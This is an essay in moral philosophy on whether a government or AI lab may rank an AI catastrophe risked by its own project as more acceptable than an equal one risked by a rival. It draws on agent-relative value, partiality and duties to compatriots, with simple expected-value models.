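# Partiality toward one's own nation or lab in ranking AI catastrophes

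## The choice between a catastrophe of one's own and a rival's

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think such a system could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. American companies and the American president have also said that it matters who builds it first. Partiality toward one's own nation or lab means finding a catastrophe risked by one's own side easier to accept than an equal catastrophe risked by a competitor. Whether anyone can justify that attitude is a question for moral philosophy, closely related to older questions about how far parents may favour their children or governments their citizens.

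The attitude has practical consequences. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said that people inside the leading labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). If the competitor's system is exactly as likely to kill everyone, stopping may save nobody, but carrying on saves nobody either. The argument for carrying on therefore needs a further premise, either that the competitor is more dangerous, which is a claim about probabilities, or that it is better for one's own side to run the risk, which is partiality or something close to it.

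### The contenders

A party's *own project* is the AI development effort of the state or company doing the ranking, and the *rival project* is its competitor's. In late 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the startup Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the developers Moonshot overtook.

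American companies have the most advanced chips and keep most of their leading models closed. US-led restrictions deny those chips to Chinese companies, which pursue wide adoption with cheaper, openly released models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Washington accuses China of extracting capabilities from American systems, and Beijing accuses Washington of wanting a monopoly.

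The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough estimate of China's lag behind the United States, because Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 on the index Raschka used, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates that the open-weight lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap looked smaller in October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, two points above the OpenAI and Google models in the comparison and three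 below Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

A lead of three or four months seems a fair estimate, though, as Raschka also cautions, labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private. With a lead that short, neither side can be sure of finishing first. The lead also doesn't show which side would be safer if it did.

A lab's rivals are not always its nation's rivals. Anthropic competes with OpenAI as well as with Moonshot, but to the American government both Anthropic and OpenAI are on the home side. American labs are also not all ahead of Chinese ones. On Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier and well behind Moonshot. A rival also may not see itself as racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China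 is yet determined to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before the United States.

### The test case

Suppose two rival projects are competing to succeed first. For one of the parties, let *p* be the probability that its own project ends in catastrophe if it succeeds first, and *q* the same probability for its rival's project. Both are 10%, and the catastrophe is human extinction. The party is asked which of these two risks it would rather the world took.

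Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists much higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, at a reported 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw more than a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. On one wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and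 After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with the much more pessimistic guesses of an audience at Harvard.

These numbers are estimates of the chance of disaster from AI in general, by any route and from any developer. They are not broken down by who gets there first, so none of them is an estimate of *p* or *q*. The 10% in the test case is therefore only a stipulation, though its size is realistic.

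An obvious objection is that the case leaves out the best option, in which neither project runs the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing serves no one's interests, not even the likely winner's, and that a state can influence whether its opponent races. They may well be right, but a person can judge which of two bad outcomes is worse while wanting neither. That judgment matters to the wider choice because a party that finds its own risk more acceptable has one less reason to hold out for an outcome in which nobody takes the risk.

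To "rank one's own risk above a rival's" can mean finding it more acceptable or finding it worse. People hold both views. A conscientious engineer might dread a disaster caused by their own company more than any other, while the company's strategists dread one caused by a competitor. There is little doubt that states do favour their own side. The main question is whether a state or company is justified in ranking its own risk higher in the first sense, as more acceptable.

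### Four grounds for a ranking

A party that finds one of two equal risks more acceptable than the other should be able to name a difference between them. The obvious candidates are who causes the harm, who suffers it, whose values shape the world if everyone survives, and which project is more likely to avoid the harm.

Most people would first distinguish the two catastrophes by who causes the harm. In ordinary morality, running someone over is very different from failing to stop a stranger from doing it, and a lab that destroys the world has likewise done something that a lab that merely watched has not. This is a reason to rank one's own risk as worse, but the comparison here leaves it out because it could hide partiality. If a government judged the two risks equal overall, it might be impartial, or its guilt and national feeling might happen to cancel out. In the test case, the party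 therefore only states a preference, and an engineering accident outside everyone's control settles which project finishes first. Real labs and governments do act, so their responsibility has to be considered before any final verdict about them.

Which project is likelier to avoid catastrophe differs from the other grounds in that it gives everyone the same reason. A farmer in Peru with no stake in either country should prefer the safer project, and so should the staff of the more dangerous one. Nothing partial is involved, which is why the test case holds *p* and *q* equal at the start. (A party may of course be biased about the numbers, and believe its own project safer because it is its own. That is a fault in its estimate.)

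Partiality affects how people judge the remaining two, who suffers and whose values prevail. *Partiality* is giving more weight to some people or aims because of one's relation to them, not because they matter more in themselves. An aunt who spends Saturday helping her niece move house, when a stranger down the road needs the help more, is being partial, and few people would blame her. A *special obligation* is a duty owed only to some people because of a relationship or past dealings. It is stronger than partiality because ignoring it is wrong, whereas partiality may be merely permitted. Someone who has borrowed fifty pounds from a neighbour, for example, must repay the neighbour even if a person across town needs the money more. Philosophers call values and reasons of this sort agent-relative because they refer to the person who has them ("my niece", "my debt").

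In the test case, who suffers makes no difference to the ranking, because extinction kills the citizens of both countries and the staff of both labs whichever project causes it. A government that cared only about its own citizens would count fewer deaths than an impartial observer would, but it would count the same deaths in either case.

That leaves whose values shape the world in the 90% of cases where nobody dies. Some simple algebra makes the point exact. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states with three possible outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe that is ruinous for both. They fix the value of a safe win at 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all). Catastrophe costs each side *C*, which can be far larger than 1. They built the model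 to ask when a moratorium would serve a state's self-interest, but the payoffs fit the test case as they stand:

- own project first: (1 − *p*) − *pC*
- rival project first: (1 − *q*)(1 − *W*) − *qC*

When *p* and *q* are equal, subtracting the second line from the first cancels the catastrophe term and leaves (1 − *p*)*W*, or 0.9*W* at a risk of 10%. At that risk, a government finds its own project preferable by nine tenths of what it stands to gain from winning, whether it thinks extinction is ten times or a million times as bad as victory is good.

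Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a more elaborate model of when to deploy a dangerous system. The loss from ruin is the same in every player's payoff, so it doesn't affect the timing, and rational players deploy even when the expected value is negative. Roussel and colleagues reach the more hopeful result that a large enough *C* makes it rational to pause. The results differ because pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe in their model, while in Tan's the race is already under way and waiting offers no protection from the other side's mistakes. The test case was set up to have the same structure as Tan's model, so the cancellation is not evidence that a real government should ignore the size of the disaster.

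The preference this formula yields is partial. A winner's 1 and a loser's 1 − *W* add up to the same total whoever wins, so an impartial observer would prefer one winner only if they believed its victory would be better for people generally, which is a different claim from "it would be ours". A small difference in risk can also reverse this preference. If *C* is 10 and one's own project has a 12% risk while the rival's has 10%, the winner's advantage must exceed about 0.24 for one's own project to come out ahead. If *C* is 100, no winner's advantage on the scale is large enough.

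The four grounds may not be the only ones. A people might feel that being destroyed by its own mistake is less of an indignity than being destroyed by someone else's, much as some patients would rather choose a risky operation themselves than have a doctor choose it for them. This preference is hard to place under any of the four grounds, and it is not obviously unreasonable. But it carries little weight against the deaths of everyone else, who would have had no choice in either case.

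### Three kinds of catastrophe

The catastrophe discussed so far has been extinction. Permanent loss of human control to AI belongs in the same category, because the people of the winning and losing countries lose control together. *Catastrophe* without further description means either of these two. Roussel and colleagues call the loss a public cost, and *C* cancels because the cost is public.

Lasting domination by one party is different. Suppose a state or company uses a perfectly obedient AI to put itself permanently in charge of everyone else. The party in charge does not experience this as a disaster, so the harm to a state depends on which project succeeded and does not cancel out when the state compares its own project with a rival's. Whose values prevail largely determines who suffers. A government might then have much stronger grounds for preferring its own project, though its citizens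 should be slower to agree, since they would gain little from sharing a nationality with a clique that ruled them permanently. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home as well as fend off one abroad.

The last kind is a limited disaster that falls unevenly, such as a malfunctioning system that takes down one country's power grid and hospitals while leaving other countries mostly intact. Special obligations to citizens can affect the ranking here, but they need not favour a country's own project. If a system is most likely to do damage where its makers have connected it to the most things, then the project's accidents will mostly do harm at home, and a government that puts its citizens first would have reason to rank its own risk as worse than a rival's. Survivors of a limited disaster can also demand compensation. Tan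 proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, and concedes that nobody could enforce the penalty after an existential catastrophe.

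## How one outcome can be ranked differently by different parties

In the test case, two governments compare the same two outcomes, with the same odds, and each prefers the one in which its own project finishes first. If they disagreed about which of two bridges was longer, at least one of them would be wrong, but preferences between outcomes may work differently. Some philosophers hold that two parties can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders and both be correct, though a government that favors its own project has a motive to accept this view.

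### One ranking for everyone or one for each party

Suppose a woman has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. If the reason is simply that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and she has just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. If it matters that this is her friend, the reason is agent-relative and does not apply to the stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives this example and traces the distinction to Thomas Nagel, who drew it in 1970 under the names "objective" and "subjective". Derek Parfit supplied the present names in 1984. In Nagel's later wording, a reason is agent-relative if its general form includes "an essential reference to the person who has it".

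Parfit called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. *Relativized Rankings* (Hammerton 2020) applies this test to rules about lying. A rule that nobody may lie is agent-relative, because it gives Akira the aim that Akira doesn't lie and Mia the aim that Mia doesn't. A rule that everyone must do their best to keep people honest is agent-neutral, because it gives Akira and Mia the same aim. "Every government should protect its own citizens" is agent-relative even though it sounds universal, because it gives Washington and Beijing different aims. Its neutral counterpart would give both the aim of bringing about a world in which governments protect their citizens, and it could oblige Washington to spend money on the safety of people in Chengdu if Beijing neglected them.

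On an agent-neutral view, there is one correct ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and anyone who ranks them differently is mistaken. On an agent-relative view, each evaluator has their own ranking. Goodness is then like nearness, in that a pub can be near to one person and far from another, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is near in itself.

### Sen's evaluator-relative ranking

Philosophers developed agent-relative rankings, which rank outcomes separately for each person, mainly to solve a puzzle about killing. Most people think that Franz must not commit a murder even if it would stop Hans and Jens from committing one each. If the badness of outcomes explains this, Franz's murder must be worse than the other two together. But the same prohibition applies to Hans, so his murder must be worse than Franz's and Jens's together. No single ranking can contain both judgments. Schroeder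 (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, sets out the puzzle in these terms and grants that a separate ranking for each person removes the contradiction.

In 1982, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed rankings that depend on who is judging, later called evaluator-relative. His *Objectivity and Position* (1992) defends the idea with an analogy to eyesight. Someone who says the moon looks small from here is describing how it looks from one position, but the remark isn't subjective. Anyone else standing in the same spot could confirm it, and it doesn't contradict an astronaut for whom the moon looked enormous. For Sen, a judgment is subjective when its source is the speaker's mind rather than the world, or when other people in the same position could not reproduce it.

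Sen thinks moral evaluation can also depend on position. A murderer and a bystander may share all their values, yet the murderer has reason to see the killing differently. Othello cannot see Desdemona's death as others can, because he strangled her. The evaluator doesn't have to be the one who acted. In Hammerton's example, a man should rank his mother's drowning as worse than a stranger's, while someone who knows neither of them should rank the two deaths equally. The man and this other person need not disagree, since they can accept the same facts and the same principle about mothers.

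The two governments in the test case could be in this situation. Suppose both accept that a government should care more about how its own citizens live than about how other people do, and suppose each country's citizens would live better if their side won. The American government then ranks an American victory first and the Chinese government ranks a Chinese victory first, even though they agree about the probabilities, what each country stands to gain, and the principle. They would exchange rankings if they exchanged places, so the difference passes Sen's test for being positional rather than subjective.

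Hammerton points out that anyone who relies on relative rankings has to accept that other people's rankings are correct relative to those people. The American government could still try to win, but it could not accuse the Chinese government of bad values just for wanting to win at the same risk.

### What "better relative to us" means

Sen also compared moral positions with views of Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from the south but not from the east. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, finds the comparison unhelpful. Everest looks different from the two sides because different patterns of light reach the eye. When Jones's son Tommy breaks a leg, Jones calls it terrible and Smith calls it a shame, but they are looking at the same broken leg, and morality has no equivalent of the light that would explain how both could be right. The best sense Regan can make of "worse from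 Jones's point of view" is that Jones ought to care more about the leg than Smith does, which seems to Regan a rather different idea.

Schroeder develops the same worry further by considering four things "better relative to us" could mean. It cannot mean "better for us", because a parent who gives up a good job to nurse a sick child does what is worse for the parent, and the theory is supposed to count this as better relative to the parent. It cannot mean "what we believe is better", because the theory would then explain Franz's duty not to murder by attributing to him a false belief about how bad his murder is. If it means only "what we prefer", it describes a preference without defending it. If it means "what we ought to promote", it cannot also explain why we ought to promote it.

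Schroeder shows how little the phrase "good-relative-to" may mean by replacing "good" with "orange". The resulting theory is that everyone should always bring about the most of what is orange-relative-to them. If "orange-relative-to" is only a label for whatever relation yields the right verdicts, this theory has the same structure and verdicts as the original, but nobody would find it appealing. Schroeder concludes that the original owes its appeal to the ordinary word "good", and that its defenders have not yet shown they are entitled to use that word. A government that calls its own victory "better relative to us" may likewise be benefiting from the appeal of the ordinary word "better".

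The most promising reply defines value through fitting attitudes. On this account, which Hammerton sets out, an outcome is better relative to someone if it is fitting for that person to prefer it. A person's actual preferences can be unfitting. For example, a father who truly doesn't mind whether the child hurt in the playground is his own has failed to respond properly. What it is fitting for a person to prefer also differs from what that person ought to promote. In a case Hammerton borrows from the philosopher Michael Smith, a child narrowly escapes a falling tree. Everyone has reason to be glad, and the child's parent has an additional reason, although the danger has passed and nobody needs to do anything.

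Schroeder replies that if "better" without qualification means that it is fitting for everyone to prefer an outcome, then whatever is better without qualification is also better relative to each person. One murder is better than two, so it would be fitting for Franz to prefer that he commit the one, which is what the theory was meant to deny. Hammerton describes two ways around the problem. Suikkanen (2009), in *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-to*, defines neutral value by what it would be fitting for an impartial spectator to prefer, so Franz's fitting preferences can conflict with it. Smith instead distinguishes two kinds of features that make an outcome good. Anyone can respond to the feature "a child is safe", but only some people can respond to "my child is safe", and the second kind may outweigh the first.

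Either of these seems good enough for the test case, which is only about what a party may prefer. Schroeder's contradiction doesn't arise there. When the two risks are equal and each side would gain the same from winning, neither outcome is better without qualification, so a partial preference has nothing to conflict with. The contradiction would arise if the government's own project were the more dangerous one. The fitting-attitudes reply also makes Regan's "rather different idea" the important one. The useful question about a government is whether it ought to care more about its own side's victory, and calling that victory "better relative to us" doesn't answer it.

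### A permission to favour one's own

A party could also be partial without claiming a ranking of its own. Consequentialism, the theory that people must always bring about the best outcome, seems to ask too much of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* illustrates this objection with the requirement to give up your life whenever doing so would save two other people. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) responds with an agent-centred prerogative, which keeps a single impersonal ranking of outcomes but does not always require people to produce the best one.

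The simplest way to limit this permission is with a multiplier, *M*. People may count their own gains and losses *M* times and everyone else's once. Suppose a man would lose 10 units of well-being by giving up the piano to volunteer at a food bank, and the people he would help would gain 25. Judged impartially, he ought to give it up. If *M* is 3, his loss counts as 30 and he may go on playing, though he would have to stop if they stood to gain 35. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, objects to Scheffler's version and proposes a prerogative in which the strength of a person's reasons is not in fixed proportion to their losses.

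The multiplier fits easily into the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*. If nobody dies, the weighted totals for the party doing the ranking are:

- own project first: *M* + (1 − *W*)
- rival project first: *M*(1 − *W*) + 1

The difference is (*M* − 1)*W*, or 0.9(*M* − 1)*W* with a 10% risk on each side. If *M* is above 1, the total is higher for the party's own project. If *M* is exactly 1, the totals are equal, so an impartial morality already allows the party to choose either. The party needs a permission to fall short of the best outcome only when its own victory would be impartially worse, for instance because its project is more dangerous.

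With a modest multiplier, a party would prefer its own riskier victory only if the winner's advantage were large. If its victory carried a 12% risk of catastrophe and its rival's carried 10%, and a catastrophe were ten times as bad as a safe win is good, a party that cared about nobody else would need a winner's advantage above about 0.24. The threshold rises to about 0.48 with an *M* of 3, and to about 0.72 with an *M* of 2. These figures leave out people in other countries, who would die in a catastrophe but may have little to gain from either victory. Including them would raise the thresholds further.

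Scheffler's prerogative only permits partiality, but many people think partiality is sometimes a duty. In another of Hammerton's cases, a father called Kimbo has one dose of antivenom, which can save either his daughter or two other children whose parents are standing by. Many people judge that he *ought* to give it to his daughter, and would think badly of him if he didn't. A government that is only permitted to favour its own project could sign a treaty letting an international project go first without wronging anyone, but if it owes its citizens a duty to favour them, they might have grounds for complaint.

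### Whether caring more is enough

According to Kagan (1982), in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, Scheffler's case for the prerogative rests on the natural independence of the personal point of view. People care about their own lives, friends and projects without first checking how much these matter impersonally. A reasonable morality, the argument goes, should make room for this. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, stresses that the prerogative is not just for selfishness, since it covers anything a person naturally wants, including somebody else's well-being.

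McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, doubts that caring more about one's compatriots can justify favouring one's own nation. If caring more about some people were enough to justify giving them priority, racists could defend themselves in the same way. McMahan thinks a mother is justified in putting her son first because of the relation between them, which anyone can recognise and which would still give her duties to him if she stopped caring. Her feelings are usually a good response to that relation, but they don't create her reason for putting him first.

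A defender of the prerogative could reply that only respectable concerns, not racist ones, earn the extra weight. I find it hard to see how this would help, since whatever makes a concern respectable would then be what justifies the extra weight.

 McMahan's objection therefore seems sound, at least against nations and companies, where the relation is what is in dispute.

It is also doubtful that a state or company has a personal standpoint. Scheffler bases his argument on what people are like. A person cannot simply decide to stop loving a brother, but a parliament or board can quickly change the aims of a country or company by a vote. A state can certainly have interests, but that is little evidence that it has a personal standpoint. Schroeder remarks that rain is good for trees, yet trees have no point of view that morality must accommodate.

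The people inside these institutions have standpoints, but their offices limit how far they may act on them. A minister may love her niece more than other people's nieces, but she still should not steer a contract to her. If a government may give extra weight to its own side, the reason more likely comes from the people it acts for. A nation may be a harder case than a state because, as McMahan notes, its members usually regard belonging to it as part of who they are. But this sense of belonging more clearly gives a standpoint to the members than to their government.

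### Own act, own people, own values

If a party's relation to a project justifies its partiality, it matters which relation the party means when it calls the project its own. It could mean at least three things: that the project's success or failure would be the party's own act, that the party's people might benefit, or that the party's values might spread.

Franz and Othello are examples of the first relation, for which philosophers developed most of the theory. This relation counts against one's own project, because if Othello has special reason to regret a death he caused, a lab has special reason to dread an extinction it causes. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who objects to chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. George thinks it would be wrong to accept, even though accepting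 would slow the weapons' development. A lab that builds dangerous AI because a competitor otherwise would has less reason to take part than George has, since if its AI is as risky as the competitor's, taking part doesn't make anyone safer. The test case sets this relation aside.

The second relation is special concern for one's own people, like a man's concern for his drowning mother. In the test case, one's own people die either way, so this concern can affect the ranking only through the cases in which everyone survives. A government that relies on it has to show that citizenship justifies special concern, as parenthood does and race does not. It also has to show separately that its citizens would live better if its own project won, which may be false.

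A person's own values are more complicated, because people hold values in two ways. A Catalan speaker may want Catalan to survive because it is her language. This wish is agent-relative. She needn't think Catalan is better than Danish, and she can see why a Dane would feel the same about Danish. If she also wants judges to be independent of the government, she probably wants this in Denmark as much as in Catalonia, which makes this wish agent-neutral.

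Most talk of whose values should shape the future sounds like the wish about judges. A government that wants freedom to prevail normally thinks freedom is good for people everywhere. That claim is impartial, so if the rival government denies it, one of them is mistaken, and Sen's rankings don't change that. The government would have to argue that its values are better, and prefer the rival's victory if the rival's values turned out to be better.

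A government might instead want its values to prevail because they are its own. On the account in Fritzson's *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* (2016), this could count as a relative value, since a person's attitudes fix what is good relative to them. But McMahan's objection then applies again, because a racist's attitudes would also fix what is good relative to the racist. Regan raises a related difficulty for a theory on which Jones should value wilderness and Smith should value energy-hungry industry. The assignment is arbitrary unless something about Jones and Smith explains the difference. A language or way of life may supply an explanation, since people can have a real relation to what they grew up with. It is less clear that this relation could justify wanting one's own way of life to govern everyone else's.

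The idea of agent-relative value allows an outcome to be better relative to one government than to another, but it does not settle which outcomes each government should rank higher. It is equally consistent with a government putting its rival's project first, or favouring citizens of a single race. Hammerton notes that rankings can be relative to each evaluator and still all be the same. A government that calls its own victory better relative to itself therefore still needs a reason for preferring it, and that reason has to come from what it owes its citizens or from the merits of its values.

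## What a state owes its citizens, and what it may do to outsiders

Most people think governments should put their own citizens first. A health ministry that spends its whole budget at home attracts little criticism, even if the same money would save more lives in a poorer country. If this priority is justified, a government might appeal to it when it finds the risk from its own AI project more acceptable than the risk from a rival's. Whether that argument succeeds depends on why citizens come first and on what a government may do to outsiders for its citizens' benefit.

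### A division of labour among states

One explanation treats favouring citizens as an efficient way of helping everyone. Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021), in *Crisis Nationalism*, illustrate it with a hospital, where patients do better if each doctor looks after particular patients than if every doctor is responsible for all of them. States divide responsibility for people in much the same way. Goodin (1988), the best-known defender of this view, argues in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* that a state's special duties are only its assigned share of the duties everyone has to everyone. On this view, special duties have no moral force of their own, so more general considerations can override them.

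McMahan objects that no parents could believe they look after their own children merely because the arrangement is efficient. That is convincing about parents, but people set up governments to get things done and don't expect affection from them. McMahan's other objection seems stronger. Affluent people are often better able to provide food and medicine to the very poor abroad than the poor's own families or compatriots are, so efficiency would require much less favouritism than rich countries practise.

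Goodin can accept much of this. According to Beaton and colleagues, he thinks safe states have to help refugees, because they have no state acting for them, and that other states must step in when a government is too weak to look after its people. But the priority for citizens is then easily overridden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* points out that if duties to a friend rest only on the general good, a person who could do the friend *x* units of good or a stranger *x* + 1 should help the stranger, unless doing so has bad side effects. A government whose duties to its citizens rest only on the general good would likewise have to help outsiders instead when that did even slightly more good.

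### What citizens owe one another

Other philosophers look for a reason in citizens' relationships with each other and with their state. Michael Blake argues from coercion. A state takes people's money and can lock them up, so it has to justify itself to them, above all to the worst off, by limiting inequality among them. Other writers argue from cooperation. Nobody gets rich without roads, courts and other people's schooling, so those who prosper owe something to the people who maintain them. Klosko, in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, argues similarly from security and other public goods, which compatriots provide together and people need for an acceptable life.

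States also coerce foreigners, through trade sanctions and armed border guards, and cooperate with them through trade and property rules. Even if these ties are too loose to count, Beaton and colleagues point out that two people cannot cancel what they owe everyone else by making an arrangement with each other. They add that philosophers who argue from coercion or cooperation mostly do so to defend greater equality at home, and accept that basic human rights abroad come first.

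Lazar (2010), in *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots*, argues that shared institutions justify some special duties to compatriots, but not a general priority for them. On the liberal view of citizenship, fellow citizens are people who do justice to one another through courts, elections and taxes. Justifying these duties by the value of the relationship would be circular, because the relationship is made up of them. Lazar thinks the relationship can justify a duty to protect the institutions against corrupt politicians, terrorists and belligerent foreign governments, since it would not survive without them. But it would survive if people gave their compatriots' interests no extra weight, so it cannot require them to do so. On this view, a government has a special reason to stop a rival from toppling its courts and parliament, but not to value its citizens' lives above other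 people's.

Nationality might ground special duties that citizenship does not. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that a social attachment can ground special duties if it is valuable in itself and does not rest on injustice. He holds that national communities meet these conditions, and that members' special obligations are part of what makes a nation an ethical community. Elsewhere, in a passage Beaton and colleagues quote, Miller describes nations as communities whose members believe they owe one another more help than they owe people in general.

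People can see themselves this way without good reason. McMahan cites experiments in which psychologists told people they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. Being told this was enough to make them favour other members of the group, even when it was false. Compatriots have more in common than that, but most are strangers, and many don't share the nation's supposed values, while plenty of foreigners do. McMahan also thinks shared values could at most permit favouritism, not require it. Two philosophers who both value rational argument may favour each other in some contexts, but if they had a duty to do so, one of them could hardly escape it by converting to mysticism.

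McMahan prefers to base duties among compatriots on reciprocity and gratitude. People who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe the other participants a fair return. They also owe something to the nation itself, which gave them a language, an education and much else, even if it is no better than its neighbours. McMahan compares this with the gratitude children owe unremarkable parents. This debt to the nation gives people a reason to help individual compatriots mainly because doing so helps the nation flourish.

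Reciprocity does not neatly justify favouring fellow citizens, because contributions do not follow borders. A Taiwanese engineer who makes chips for an American AI system has contributed more to it than most Americans have, and a newborn American has contributed nothing. Gratitude to the nation can extend to the newborn, who is a member of it, but it does not permit taking from outsiders to benefit the nation, just as a debt to one's parents does not permit repaying them with a neighbour's savings.

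Vernon (2007), in *States of Risk*, bases compatriot preference on shared danger rather than shared benefit. Fellow citizens expose each other to the risk that their state will abuse its power, to the consequences of political choices, and to pressure to conform. A footnote cites an estimate that governments have killed more than four times as many of their own people as enemy action has. On this view, citizens who support a state that can do this to any of them ought to protect each other from it.

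In a review of Vernon's later book *Cosmopolitan Regard*, Miller (2011) questions whether the state adds to the risks people face. Without a state, officials could not wrongfully imprison anyone, but there would be a good deal of robbery and murder. A legitimate state reduces the danger overall, so people benefit from joining it, and Miller asks, "If everyone benefits, who owes what to whom?" This is a good objection when applied to a reasonably decent state, where few people are worse off than they would be with no government.

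None of these grounds is secure. Reciprocity and shared institutions are probably the most plausible for a state, because a government acts for people who jointly pay for it and have to obey it. But they support only a limited priority for those people, and what that priority permits depends on the kind of disaster the government faces.

### Why the weight on citizens cancels

Suppose a government counts each citizen's life *w* times as much as a foreigner's, so a *w* of 1 means impartiality. Vernon (2010), in *Compatriot preference and the Iteration Proviso*, suggests ways to measure how strongly people prefer their compatriots, such as comparing the front-page space that newspapers give to domestic and international news. These would measure how much weight people give their compatriots, not how much they should. The case of extinction doesn't require a value for *w*.

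If *D* citizens and *F* foreigners would die, the government counts the loss as *wD* + *F*. In extinction, *D* is the whole population of the country and *F* is everyone else, whichever project is responsible. The expected losses are therefore:

- own project first: *p*(*wD* + *F*)
- rival project first: *q*(*wD* + *F*)

The bracket is the same in both lines, so only *p* and *q* affect the comparison. For a country of 340 million people in a world of 8.2 billion, raising *w* from 1 to 100 makes extinction count as about five times as bad, whichever project causes it. If its own project has a 10% risk of causing extinction and the rival's has a 9% risk, a government that cares only about its citizens' survival should want the rival to go first.

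Extinction kills all of a state's current citizens and prevents the births of all future ones, so a government cannot fulfil any special duty to them by choosing one extinction over another. This is true however much it owes its people, and whether it owes them out of reciprocity or for some other reason.

Even a government that gave no weight to foreigners could not justify much recklessness by pointing out that surviving citizens might live better after their own side's victory. If its project were two percentage points more dangerous than the rival's, it would be adding two percentage points to each citizen's chance of being killed, and it would need to show that victory was worth that risk to the citizens themselves.

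### Caution at home

The two risks may be equally large but not equally easy to reduce. A government can usually order its own developers to run more tests, delay a release or shut down a system. It can offer a rival government safety research, bargain with it or threaten it, but it cannot give orders to the rival's laboratories. If its duty is to keep its citizens alive, it should focus its effort where it can protect them most, which may well be at home.

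Slowing down for safety makes the rival more likely to finish first, but if the two projects start out equally risky, this doesn't make the citizens less safe. Suppose the government's own project has a 60% chance of finishing first, and each project has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then 10%. More testing cuts the risk of the government's project to 6% but also cuts its chance of finishing first to 40%. The overall risk is now 40% of 6% plus 60% of 10%, or 8.4%. The citizens are safer even though their country is now likely to lose. Racing harder and neglecting the tests would have improved the government's chance of winning but left the overall risk at 10% or higher.

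The calculation assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival saw a chance to win and cut corners, raising its risk to 13%, the overall risk would be 10.2%, slightly higher than at the start. The rival might equally well relax. The calculation also leaves out whatever else the citizens would lose if the rival won. A government could reasonably weigh that loss against the lower risk of death, but it couldn't describe racing as the way to keep its citizens alive.

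### A disaster that falls unevenly

The weight a government gives its citizens matters when failures of the two projects would kill different people. Suppose a malfunctioning AI system would cause a disaster from which most of humanity recovers. A failure of the rival's system would kill 50 million of the government's citizens and 100 million foreigners, while an equally likely failure of the government's own system would kill 10 million of its citizens and 200 million foreigners.

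Suppose a government counts each citizen's life as *w* foreign lives. The rival's disaster, which would kill 50 million citizens and 100 million foreigners, then counts as (50*w* + 100) million foreign lives. The government's own disaster, which would kill 10 million citizens and 200 million foreigners, counts as (10*w* + 200) million. The two are equal when *w* is 2.5.

| Weight on each citizen (*w*) | Rival's disaster | Own disaster |
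|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 210 |
| 2.5 | 225 | 225 |
| 5 | 350 | 250 |

Counted impartially, the government's own disaster is worse by 60 million deaths, but if *w* is above 2.5, the rival's is worse. So special obligations to citizens can reverse this ranking without any appeal to national values or to who deserves to win.

Whether favoring its own citizens leads a government to rank a rival's disaster as worse than its own depends on where the deaths would fall. If a country's own system did most of its damage at home, the figures might be reversed, with 50 million citizens dying in the country's own disaster and 10 million in the rival's. A government with a *w* above 2.5 would then have to rank its own risk as the worse one.

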